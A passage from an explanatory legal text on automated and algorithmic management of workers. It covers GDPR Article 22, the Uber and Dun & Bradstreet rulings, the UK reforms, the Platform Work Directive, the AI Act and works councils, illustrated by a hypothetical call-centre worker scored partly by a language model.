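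The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had dealt with the second condition, "solely", eight months earlier, in judgments given on 4 April 2023. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, most of them working in the UK, had sued in the Netherlands because the companies responsible for their data were based there.

In one of the cases, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, ending their work on the platform. Its software had detected signs of fraud, and Uber maintained that a specialist team had then investigated and made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to explain adequately what its staff had done or how qualified they were. The appeal court concluded that the staff's involvement had been little more than symbolic. It therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions and required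 Uber to give the drivers information about the logic behind them.

The main issue was evidence. Uber had a team, and some of its members may have examined the cases carefully. But the drivers could not see what went on inside the company, so Uber had to prove that the involvement was real. A company that keeps no record of what its reviewers look at will find this hard to prove, even if they review cases well.

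The other judgments concerned routine management. The court found that Uber's software for matching drivers with passengers and setting fares made automated decisions that significantly affected drivers. It reached a similar conclusion about Ola's fraud scores and earnings profiles. A single ride makes little difference to a driver's income, but the allocation of rides over months largely determines it. By the same reasoning, software that gives Ines the long billing calls could affect her significantly even if no single call does. The companies argued that explaining their systems would expose trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a reason to refuse the drivers an explanation.

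Regulators can also act even if no driver sues. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press explainer, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. This is a secondary account, and only the regulator's decision can show how much of the fine relates to Article 22.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what counts as an explanation

In February 2025, the Court of Justice considered what an explanation must contain, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. Austrian authorities and courts agreed that the agency owed her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, but disagreed about whether it had provided enough, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful"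 required.

The Court of Justice held that an agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, because most people couldn't use either to work out how the agency reached the result. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

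For Ines, such an explanation could be very short. If she had closed 129 calls in week 3 instead of 128, her score would have been exactly 70, the run of three weeks below the threshold would have ended, and the software would not have recommended a warning. She could understand that at once and check it with a calculator.

It would also miss the grader's mistake, which was marking two dropped calls as hang-ups. She needed the twenty transcripts and their marks to find it. The ruling helps her here too, because she is entitled to an explanation of how the company used her data, including the transcript marks. But a company that picks the most convenient "what if" could give an accurate explanation that leaves the error hidden.

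The court also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't decide in advance that trade secrets take priority. The Houston teachers had no comparable procedure. With one, an official could have examined the code behind their scores without publishing it, and the teachers might have learned what they needed to challenge a score.

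### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new articles, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation may now let software take a significant decision without relying on one of the three exceptions, provided that it puts safeguards in place.

| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Permitted with safeguards, with two restrictions |
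| Use of special category data | Only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest | Only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law and a substantial public interest both justify it |
| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, expressing a view, contesting the decision | The same three, plus information about the decision |
| Power to define the terms | Courts | Courts, and ministers with Parliament's approval |

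Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the definition has to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates someone's characteristics, such as performance at work, and Ines's score is an obvious example.

Article 22B's restriction on special category data could affect employers who automate attendance management. Suppose the broadband company's software counts sick days and issues warnings automatically. Sick days reveal something about a worker's health, so the company would need her explicit consent, or a contractual or legal need for the decision together with a substantial public interest. A list of closed calls contains no special category data, so the company could automate a warning based on it much more freely.

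The second restriction is that organisations can't justify a solely automated decision using "recognised legitimate interests", a list of public-interest purposes that they can otherwise rely on without weighing them against the individual's interests. They can still rely on ordinary legitimate interests, which do require that weighing, and many employers will probably choose this basis.

Under the safeguards in Article 22C, Ines would have to be given information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. All of this can happen after the warning takes effect. Parliament has effectively replaced much of the protection before a decision with a right of appeal.

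Article 22D lets ministers declare that particular kinds of human involvement do or do not count as meaningful, if both Houses of Parliament approve. A future government could use this power either to demand more of reviewers or to declare that a quick approval is enough.

The same act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A team leader with an "approve all" button has that opportunity every Friday, so the decisions she approves would not count. Parliament evidently could have applied the same test to ordinary employers, but it chose the word "meaningful" instead.

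### Factory pay and a lateness warning

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained what it takes "meaningful" to require in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can have an actual impact on the outcome;
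- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These overlap a good deal with the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective reviewer. The draft has less about the reviewer's own state and motives. Carl, who clicked "approve all" at the end of a fourteen-hour shift, would fail because he didn't review anything, but Dana, who approved bad warnings to protect her bonus, might pass.

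Two of the ICO's examples come from the workplace. In one, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets her rate of pay for each shift, and nobody reviews the result. The decision is solely automated, and because it affects her pay, it can be significant enough for the new articles to apply. In the other, a clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a certain number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. That decision has meaningful human involvement, even though all the evidence came from the clocking-in system.

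The examples differ in what the systems produce, as well as in whether a manager is involved. The factory system makes a prediction, which a reviewer would find hard to check, whereas the clocking-in system records when somebody arrived. An HR manager can ask the employee whether she was really late and why. If a factory manager had to confirm 300 predicted pay rates every morning, the company could hardly call that review meaningful, even though a person would have approved each rate. The lateness example also gives no detail on whether the manager asked about a broken clock or a train strike, or had ever declined to issue a warning.

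It is unclear whether lateness warnings would count as solely automated decisions if the employer removed the HR manager and let the software send them by itself. The ICO thinks software makes no decision when it merely applies a simple rule that a person has set. For example, a shop that accepts certain payment cards has made that decision itself, even though a machine turns the other cards away. An employer could argue that "five late arrivals means a warning" is the same kind of rule. But the ICO also states that designing a system doesn't count as meaningful involvement in the decisions it later makes. The difference seems to be whether the software evaluates personal information. Ines's score involves such an evaluation, especially because a language model marks her transcripts. Counting late arrivals is much closer to the payment card example, even though a warning matters far more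 than a declined card.

The guidance is firmer about timing and coverage. A person has to be involved before the decision takes effect, so a bank that reviews its automatic credit limits only when a customer complains is taking solely automated decisions. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of how a person was involved.

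This conflicts with selective review, in which an employer with 1,000 flags a month examines only the 240 most doubtful. Under the ICO's draft, the other 760 would be solely automated decisions. In the UK, the employer could accept this and give those 760 workers the safeguards. In the EU, it would need an exception for each of them, so it would have more reason to give every flag a brief review. A sensible compromise would be to drop the 760 flags that nobody has time to examine, or to use them only to offer training.

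Few organisations think these rules apply to them. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's effects, cites a survey in which 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO says many organisations call their systems "decision support" because somebody is involved at some stage. In another survey it cites, 84 per cent of businesses using AI said they checked its output, but only 67 per cent reported significant checking. Some of the businesses that check output less thoroughly may well be making decisions that are effectively automated, although the survey covered every use of AI, not just decisions about people.

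In June 2026 the guidance was still a draft, and the ICO had not yet issued its planned statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The code would carry more weight because courts must take such codes into account where they are relevant. An employer should check for updates to both before relying on the details.

### The proposal to change Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposed Article 22 would replace people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of the circumstances in which organisations may take them. The three exceptions would remain, but the contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

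That phrase could matter a lot to employers. At present, a company that could easily have a manager read twenty job applications will struggle to show that it needs software to reject them. Under the proposal, the fact that a manager could read them would no longer count against the company. It would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract, but every employer has to decide whom to hire before it can sign one. If that is enough to make the decision necessary, the exception would cover almost any hiring decision.

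The Commission argues that the current wording leaves companies unsure of what they may do, and that people keep the right to human intervention after an automated decision. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), replies in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could make automation "necessary" by designing its service around it. For example, a firm that has dismissed its recruiters would need software to choose its staff.

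The EU's data protection authorities responded in February 2026. The EDPB and EDPS's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the joint opinion of the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies strongly opposed narrowing the definition of personal data, but said only that the change to Article 22 needs "fine-tuning" and asked for clarification to make it meaningful and legally sound.

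The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have gone further in protecting the existing Article 22. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text that appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the article's structure. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a recital in the revised draft from May restated people's right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions.

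The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Three accounts of its changes to the GDPR do not mention Article 22: Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary; a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers; and Tomas Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a German news report. The Council most likely left the article largely unchanged, as its earlier drafts did. But a summary can easily omit a small change to a recital or a single phrase, so the exact wording has to come from the Council's own text, document ST 14756/26.

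The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. Two of its committees published a joint draft report in June, and MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) notes that the joint draft largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft. Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only then. According to Lewis Silkin, EU leaders aim to finish all the simplification packages by the end of 2027. Article 22 applies as it stands in the meantime.

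Another part of the package could affect workers almost as much. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests for personal data as abusive if people made them for purposes other than data protection. Uber drivers have requested their data to gather evidence about how the company treated them, and an employer could easily describe that as another purpose. The EDPB and EDPS objected to this test. Lewis Silkin reports that the Council would instead look for an "abusive intention", such as sending many near-identical requests solely to harm the company. A union that helps fifty drivers request their data should be safe under that wording because it wants the data, though its requests might look near-identical.

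A European Trade Union Institute study concludes that the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights, Muna Turki (2026) reports in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, adds that workers find violations harder to prove when employers have to document less, and that this could also weaken newer protections, such as those in the EU's Platform Work Directive.

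### The manager who always follows the score

Suppose Ines's team leader reads every file before approving a warning. She has the authority to cancel any warning but has not done so in two years. It is hard to say whether she or the software is making the decisions.

The team leader's record of agreeing with the software doesn't by itself show whether she is finding its mistakes, particularly if she has seen only a few cases. If one recommendation in twenty is wrong, even a reviewer who catches every error has a 36 per cent chance of agreeing with all of the first twenty, but less than a 1 per cent chance of agreeing with all of the first hundred. After two years of unbroken agreement, either the software is remarkably accurate or she is missing its mistakes.

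In the EU, Ines's employer would have a weak case. The authorities' guidance treats the routine application of a profile, without real influence on the result, as solely automated. Under the Amsterdam judgments, the company would have to prove that the team leader's reading made a difference, and SCHUFA suggests that a score which always determines the outcome may itself be the decision. The company's best answer to SCHUFA is that the court was closing a gap that arose because a credit agency calculated the score and a bank acted on it. Here one employer does both, so Ines knows whom to ask for an explanation. A court could accept that distinction and still find that the team leader's involvement was symbolic.

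A UK court might well decide the other way. The team leader has authority and reads the data, and if she is properly trained she meets most of the ICO's criteria, none of which specifies how often a reviewer must disagree. The HR manager in the lateness example might never have disagreed either. UK courts may take SCHUFA into account, but it doesn't bind them because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK had left the EU. Two points count against the employer. The ICO wants the review to have an actual impact on the outcome, and Article 22A requires attention to profiling, on which Ines's score depends entirely.

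How the team leader would handle a bad recommendation should settle whether she makes the decision. A company could test this by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones. If she cancels most of them, that is good evidence that she decides, whatever her record on real cases, but if she approves them too, reading the files has made no difference. Neither the EU authorities nor the ICO requires such a test, but it would show whether the human reviewer makes the decision, which Uber couldn't show.

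If the software took the decision, an EU employer has probably broken the law unless an exception applies, while a UK employer has to give Ines information and a way to contest the warning. If the team leader took it, Ines loses the specific protections of Article 22 or its UK replacements, although she can still ask for her data and have mistakes in it corrected. She could therefore have fewer rights because a manager glanced at her file than if nobody had looked at it. An employer can avoid this by letting every worker who receives a warning see the evidence and contest the warning, without first settling who took the decision.

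## European Union rules on AI and algorithmic management at work

Ines's rights under Article 22 depend on whether her team leader or the software took the decision. Two newer EU laws largely avoid that problem because they also cover software that only helps a person to decide. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who get their work through an app or website. The AI Act, also of 2024, sets stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm, and its high-risk category includes most AI that employers use to hire, evaluate and dismiss people. The Directive doesn't cover Ines, because she doesn't work for a platform, and the AI Act's main duties for employers don't start until December 2027.

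### Who counts as a platform worker

Suppose Marek takes the same kind of support calls as Ines, but works from home through an app that sells customer support to companies by the call. The app assigns his calls, scores them, and suspends his account if his scores stay low. His contract describes him as self-employed.

The Platform Work Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers a business that meets four conditions. The business provides a service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, a customer requests the service, organising individuals' paid work is an essential part of it, and the business uses automated systems to monitor people or to take or support decisions about them. Marek's app meets all four. Ines's employer sells broadband, and organising call-centre work is incidental to that, so the directive almost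 certainly doesn't cover her.

Marek may be an employee, whatever the wording of his contract. If the facts show that the platform directs and controls his work, the law presumes that he is one, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The use of software to manage him is part of the evidence. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

Most of the rules on algorithmic management protect him either way. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), a guide for businesses, notes that a platform can't avoid them by proving that its workers are genuinely self-employed. But the rules on health and safety and on consultation cover only people who count as employees. The rights to an explanation and a review also don't cover "business users", a term from a 2019 regulation for traders who reach consumers through online marketplaces.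 Marek's calls are a service to companies, so this shouldn't affect him, but a self-employed plumber who finds household customers through an app might have to rely on the 2019 regulation instead.

### Evaluations, human decisions and time limits

A platform's automated systems must not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data about them when they aren't working or offering to work, or predict whether they will join a union. By Marek's first working day, the platform must tell him the main factors its systems use and how much each one counts, so he would know if closed calls made up half his score.

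At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions have affected workers, and must involve their representatives. It must have enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for doing the job. This protection should help overseers whose managers object to overrides, but it might not help someone like Dana, who wanted a bonus and had no punishment to fear.

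Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or make any other decision that harms the worker as much. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive has no exceptions for these cases, so a platform that deactivates drivers for suspected fraud, as Uber did, must always have a person make the decision.

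The directive doesn't specify what that person must consider. It requires the overseers and the contact person who explains decisions to have competence and authority, but doesn't expressly require the same of whoever takes the decision. If an employee approved forty suspensions an hour, a court would have to determine whether she was really making those decisions, much as it would under Article 22. A written warning like Ines's probably does less harm than a suspension, so Marek's app could most likely send one automatically.

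Marek can also dispute a decision afterwards. The directive calls this "human review", though it is closer to an appeal, because the decision may already have taken effect.

| What Marek can obtain | Time limit |
|---|---|
| An explanation of any decision that software took or supported | Without undue delay |
| Written reasons for a suspension, a refused payment or another serious decision | By the date the decision takes effect |
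| A written reply to a request for review | Two weeks after the platform receives the request |
| Correction of a decision that infringed his rights | Two weeks after the platform adopted the decision |

Under the last two limits, the deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the deadline for replying to a review request. Suppose the platform suspends Marek on 1 March and he asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, but if the suspension infringed his rights, the platform should have corrected it by 15 March. National governments could remove this mismatch by requiring a faster reply, since the directive sets only minimum standards.

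If the platform can't correct the decision, it owes Marek compensation. It must also prevent similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. Australian officials had no such duty when tribunals found fault with Robodebt. However, the platform's duty arises only if the decision infringed Marek's rights, and the platform could argue that a wrong mark for one call didn't infringe any of them.

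### The missed deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted three that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, listed the same three the day before the deadline. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, a report for the news site EUobserver, put the final number at four. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian account of that report, named Lithuania as the fourth.

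According to the news site 444, about ten of the other 23 countries had finished consultations or published plans, Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch found that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law by late November.

The delay matters to Marek because a directive binds governments, so he generally can't enforce it against a private company until his country implements it. Judges have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and he might be able to sue the government for losses the delay caused him, but neither is likely to get his account back within two weeks.

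The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in passing a law to protect whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

National laws passed late may also weaken workers' protection. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, is not very alarmed by delays in countries with recent or approaching elections, such as Denmark and Spain. But she sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce workers' protection in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The directive bars governments from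 using it as a reason to lower the general level of protection for platform workers, but that clause doesn't mention employees in other sectors.

### What the AI Act requires of employers

The AI Act's high-risk category includes AI that employers use to recruit or select people, for example by filtering applications. It also includes AI used in decisions about working terms, promotion and dismissal, in allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, and in monitoring and evaluating performance. A system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside the category, but not if it profiles people.

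The language model that marks Ines's transcripts would normally be high-risk under the Act, because it is AI and evaluates her performance. Software that only applies rules people wrote, such as the formula that combines her three measures, is not AI under the Act. If the company dropped the language model and based warnings only on closed calls and star ratings, the Act probably wouldn't apply, even though a warning would harm Ines just as much.

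The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, here the employer. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The employer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

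Helping the four team leaders who failed to stop a bad warning would have taken both a better-designed system and changes by their employer. A better design would have helped Amir, whose override did nothing, and Beth, who saw only the score. Only the employer could have changed Carl's shifts and Dana's bonus.

Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the Act doesn't require them to seek workers' agreement or even their opinion. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Those logs could help Ines prove that her line had dropped. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes information and oversight as the only duties the Act puts on employers, leaving out those on instructions,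 monitoring and logs.

Ines could use the Act's right to an explanation to ask her employer what part the grader played in a decision and what the main elements of that decision were. The right applies if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system, has a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and, in her view, harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so she would still have the right if her team leader had read the file.

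These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year moved them to 2 December 2027 for the systems employers use. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably be of little use to workers before then.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Ines's employer therefore can't use software to check her voice for irritation. It could still use a language model to check a transcript for irritation, because written words aren't biometric data. Marek's platform couldn't do either, since the directive bans the use of data about emotional states, whatever the source.

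### Overseeing a system and deciding a case

Somebody who decides cases asks whether Marek should lose his account. Somebody who oversees the system asks whether it treats people correctly in general, and needs different evidence to find out. Suppose that Marek's platform has 1,000 agents, 200 of whom live in areas with unreliable phone lines. In one month the software recommends 42 suspensions:

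| | Agents | Recommended suspensions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable lines | 200 | 18 | 9% |
| Reliable lines | 800 | 24 | 3% |

An employee who decides the 42 cases one at a time may never notice the pattern, but an overseer who compares the two groups will see it immediately. If the agents with bad lines are otherwise like their colleagues, about six of them would have been flagged even with good lines, so the bad lines probably account for the other twelve.

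The overseer can't tell from the table which twelve of the eighteen they are, so somebody has to open the files and listen to the calls. She can have the software repaired for everyone, but if that takes a month, Marek still needs a person to stop his suspension on Monday.

The Platform Work Directive requires a platform both to evaluate its systems and to have a person decide each suspension. The AI Act requires human oversight but doesn't require a human to make any employment decision. An overseer must be able to reverse a mark, but the employer doesn't have to show her every mark before it takes effect. An employer could therefore comply with the AI Act's oversight rules while letting software issue warnings by itself. The main EU rule restricting this would be Article 22 of the GDPR.

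### What ordinary employees lack

If both work in a country that has implemented the directive, Marek has more rights than Ines in several respects, though national law may give her more than this:

| | Marek, under the directive | Ines now | Ines from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must decide whether to end the contract | Always | Unless an exception to Article 22 applies | No change |
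| Explanation of a decision that software only supported | Yes | No specific EU right | Yes, if it rests on high-risk AI and affects her significantly |
| Time limit for a reply when she contests a decision | Two weeks | Normally one month, and only for solely automated decisions | No change |
| Evaluation of the system | At least every two years, involving workers' representatives | No fixed interval | The employer must monitor high-risk AI, with no fixed interval |
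| Representatives' role before a new system | Information and consultation, for those who count as employees | Consultation if it substantially changes how work is organised | Also information about high-risk AI |

Starting with platforms made sense because they were the first companies to manage large numbers of people by software. But two people who do the same work under the same kind of score now have different protection if one gets her calls from an employer and the other from an app.

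### Parliament's request

On 17 December 2025, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law to close this gap, which Parliament can't formally do itself. According to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*, 451 members voted in favour and 45 against, with 153 abstentions.

The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) recommends rules for every worker and employer in the EU. It uses the directive's definition of algorithmic management, so Ines's formula would count whether or not it was AI. Employers would have to tell workers about the systems in use, their effect on working conditions, and who oversees them. Parliament wants oversight to be more than "a formalistic exercise", and warns about automation bias.

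ITPro reports that a human would always decide on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, changes in pay and disciplinary action. Ines would be better off in this respect than Marek is now, because a written warning is normally disciplinary action, even if it does less harm than a suspension.

Parliament also wants employers to consult workers' representatives about any new system that directly affects pay, evaluation, tasks or working time, and about updates to existing ones. Including updates makes sense because a new version of the grader can change everybody's marks. But a supplier might update its model every month, and few representatives would want a formal consultation each time. An employer and its staff could agree to test each version on the same hundred old transcripts and consult only if the average mark changed by more than, say, two points.

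Some of the recommendations need narrowing. One would ban any processing of special categories of data, including health data. Read literally, that would stop employers from recording sick leave, which they must do to pay sick pay. Parliament presumably meant to keep such data out of scoring systems, and a law would have to limit the ban to that use.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission replied to Parliament on 10 March 2026, according to its *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026). Agence Europe considered the reply vague, but in it the Commission committed to a legislative act, to follow consultation with unions and employers.

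That act is likely to be the Quality Jobs Act, which is also meant to cover health and safety, subcontracting, the transition to a green and digital economy, and enforcement. Twelve trade unions and 22 employers' organisations replied to a first consultation in December 2025 and January 2026. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) announced a second one on 20 July, which ran until 28 September. The Brussels Times reports that, on algorithmic management, the second consultation concentrated on making automated decisions transparent and limiting excessive monitoring. *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper from the time of that consultation, notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several laws.

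According to Castania's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità*, at the start of December 2026 the Commission was still preparing to present the act that month. There was no proposed text yet, so any account of the rights it will give workers is a forecast. Ines would also have a long wait after publication. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and countries had until December 2026 to implement it. On the same timetable, a directive proposed in December 2026 would take effect at the end of 2031.

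### What unions and employers want

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants a separate directive on AI and algorithmic systems at work. ETUC (2025) calls for employers to disclose the logic and effects of their systems, for mandatory union involvement in decisions to use them, and for a right for workers to "challenge and overturn AI decisions". In its formal reply to the first consultation, the ETUC again asks for binding law (ETUC, 2026).

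Employers' organisations mostly think that existing law is enough. In a joint statement published by DigitalEurope (2025), business groups asked Parliament to reject the recommendations, arguing that the AI Act, the GDPR and labour law already form a comprehensive framework and that companies need clarity about those laws instead. The German employers' confederation warns that new rules would fragment the law further and put at risk some of the €330 billion that generative AI could add to Germany's economy (BDA, 2026). BusinessEurope (2026) says that good jobs result from competitiveness, and Pape's briefing reports its concern that excessive regulation could damage competitiveness and negotiations between unions and employers.

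Bitkom (2026), which represents Germany's digital industry, lists the Platform Work Directive among the laws that it says already provide sufficient safeguards. This argument is weak in Ines's case because the directive doesn't apply to her.

Employers have a stronger case when they ask for time. The AI Act's duties for these systems haven't started, so nobody knows how well they will work, and Parliament asked the Commission to avoid overlapping laws. But it's already clear that the Act won't cover formulas that aren't AI and won't require that a person decide on dismissals. A short law on those two points would be easier to justify by the employers' own reasoning than one that repeated the Act's duties on information and oversight.

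### Works councils

Most of these rights help Ines only after the company has chosen a system. Social Europe argues that workers should be able to bargain over a system's introduction and design, because telling them about it shortly before installation gives them no real influence. Germany has had a version of this bargaining right for decades.

In German workplaces with at least five permanent employees, staff can elect a works council to represent them. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technical equipment designed to monitor behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court includes any equipment capable of monitoring people, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. This is called co-determination, and is much stronger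 than consultation, in which the employer must listen but can then go ahead.

If Ines worked in Germany, her works council could refuse to accept the scoring system until the company agreed to reduce targets after phone outages, count billing calls separately and let agents see their marked transcripts. It could insist that the company use the grader's marks for training and never for warnings. It could also bring in an expert at the employer's expense, and the law treats an expert as necessary when the council has to assess AI. The Platform Work Directive, by comparison, requires a platform to pay for the representatives' expert only if the platform has more than 250 workers in the country.

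Co-determination has gaps too. Fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees have a works council. The right also depends on whether a tool can be used to monitor employees, so an employer may not need the council's agreement to introduce a tool that changes people's work. In January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop a company from allowing staff to use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company couldn't see what they typed and so couldn't use the tool to monitor them.

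An agreement also needs enforcing. One German employer agreed with its works council on which staff data it could transfer to test new personnel software, but transferred more than the agreement allowed. In 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded an employee €200 in damages. Few people would go to court for €200, so the works council has to check whether the employer follows the agreement.

Social Europe describes an OECD experiment on involving workers in design. In three German manufacturing firms, workers, managers and works councils consulted each other and could produce designs "judged to preserve productivity gains while improving job quality". This is encouraging, but a favourable judgement of a design is weaker evidence than measurements taken after a firm has used it for a year. Results from three firms in a country with strong works councils also can't show what would happen in a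 Spanish hotel or an Irish call centre with no union.

### Better design or better review?

The experiment didn't compare consultation with the review of individual cases, so it can't show which protects workers better. That probably depends on where a system's mistakes come from. In the earlier example, an employer's software flagged 1,000 workers a month, 100 of them wrongly, and reviewers caught 40 of those 100 errors. Suppose dropped calls caused 50 of the wrong flags. If staff representatives had pointed this out and the company had fixed it before launch, 50 workers would never have been wrongly flagged, ten more than the reviewers caught.

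If dropped calls caused only 20 of the wrong flags, the reviewers would have helped more people. Consultation therefore prevents more wrong penalties than review if it removes a larger share of errors than reviewers catch. Doing both would prevent even more, sparing 70 of the original 100 people an undeserved penalty if consultation removed 50 errors in advance and reviewers caught 40 per cent of the rest. The reviewers also cancelled 45 correct flags, while the design fix wouldn't wrongly clear anyone.

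Consultation can also change an unreasonable target, which reviewing warnings can't do. Social Europe cites a Eurofound study that links algorithmic performance monitoring to more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The study doesn't prove that monitoring causes these problems, but if it does, the problems also affect workers who never receive a warning and so have no case to review.

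So the claim that workers gain more from a say in design than from case review seems right for targets, weights and faults that affect many people. It is less convincing for rare circumstances. Representatives can't foresee every unusual problem, such as a broken headset, and they answer to a majority. The day shift might accept a target that is much harder to meet at night, when the difficult calls come in, or one that someone with a disability can't meet at all. Those workers need a person who can review their case and make an exception.

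Representatives also have to negotiate before anyone has seen the system fail. The grader's mistake about dropped calls was found only because Ines appealed, and with an evaluation every two years it could otherwise have lasted many months. To shorten that time, an agreement could require the company to give representatives a monthly list of successful appeals that omits names and states the cause of each mistake. Three successful appeals over dropped calls on one list would be enough reason to ask the supplier about the grader.

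## Employment law in the United States and the United Kingdom

Suppose Ines loses her job. Some months after her warning, she scores below 70 for another three weeks, the last at 69.75, and the software recommends dismissal. Her team leader approves it in under a minute without opening the transcripts. The grader has again marked two dropped calls as hang-ups, and the correct score was 70.75.

In most of the United States, the wrong score would make no legal difference to Ines's dismissal, because private employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. This is called employment at will. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause once probation ends. In the other states, employers still can't legally dismiss someone for certain reasons, such as race, sex or refusing to break the law, and most union contracts require a good reason for dismissal.

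In the UK, employees who have worked for their employer long enough are entitled to a fair reason and a fair procedure if they are dismissed. Employers therefore already have to check the evidence against them, whether it comes from a colleague, a camera or a language model. American states that want a similar check on automated decisions have to pass new laws.

### How a UK tribunal would treat the score

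The Employment Rights Act 1996 allows an employer to dismiss an employee for her conduct or capability, for redundancy, because the law prevents her from doing the job, or for "some other substantial reason". The employer has to prove its reason. An employment tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably in dismissing her for that reason.

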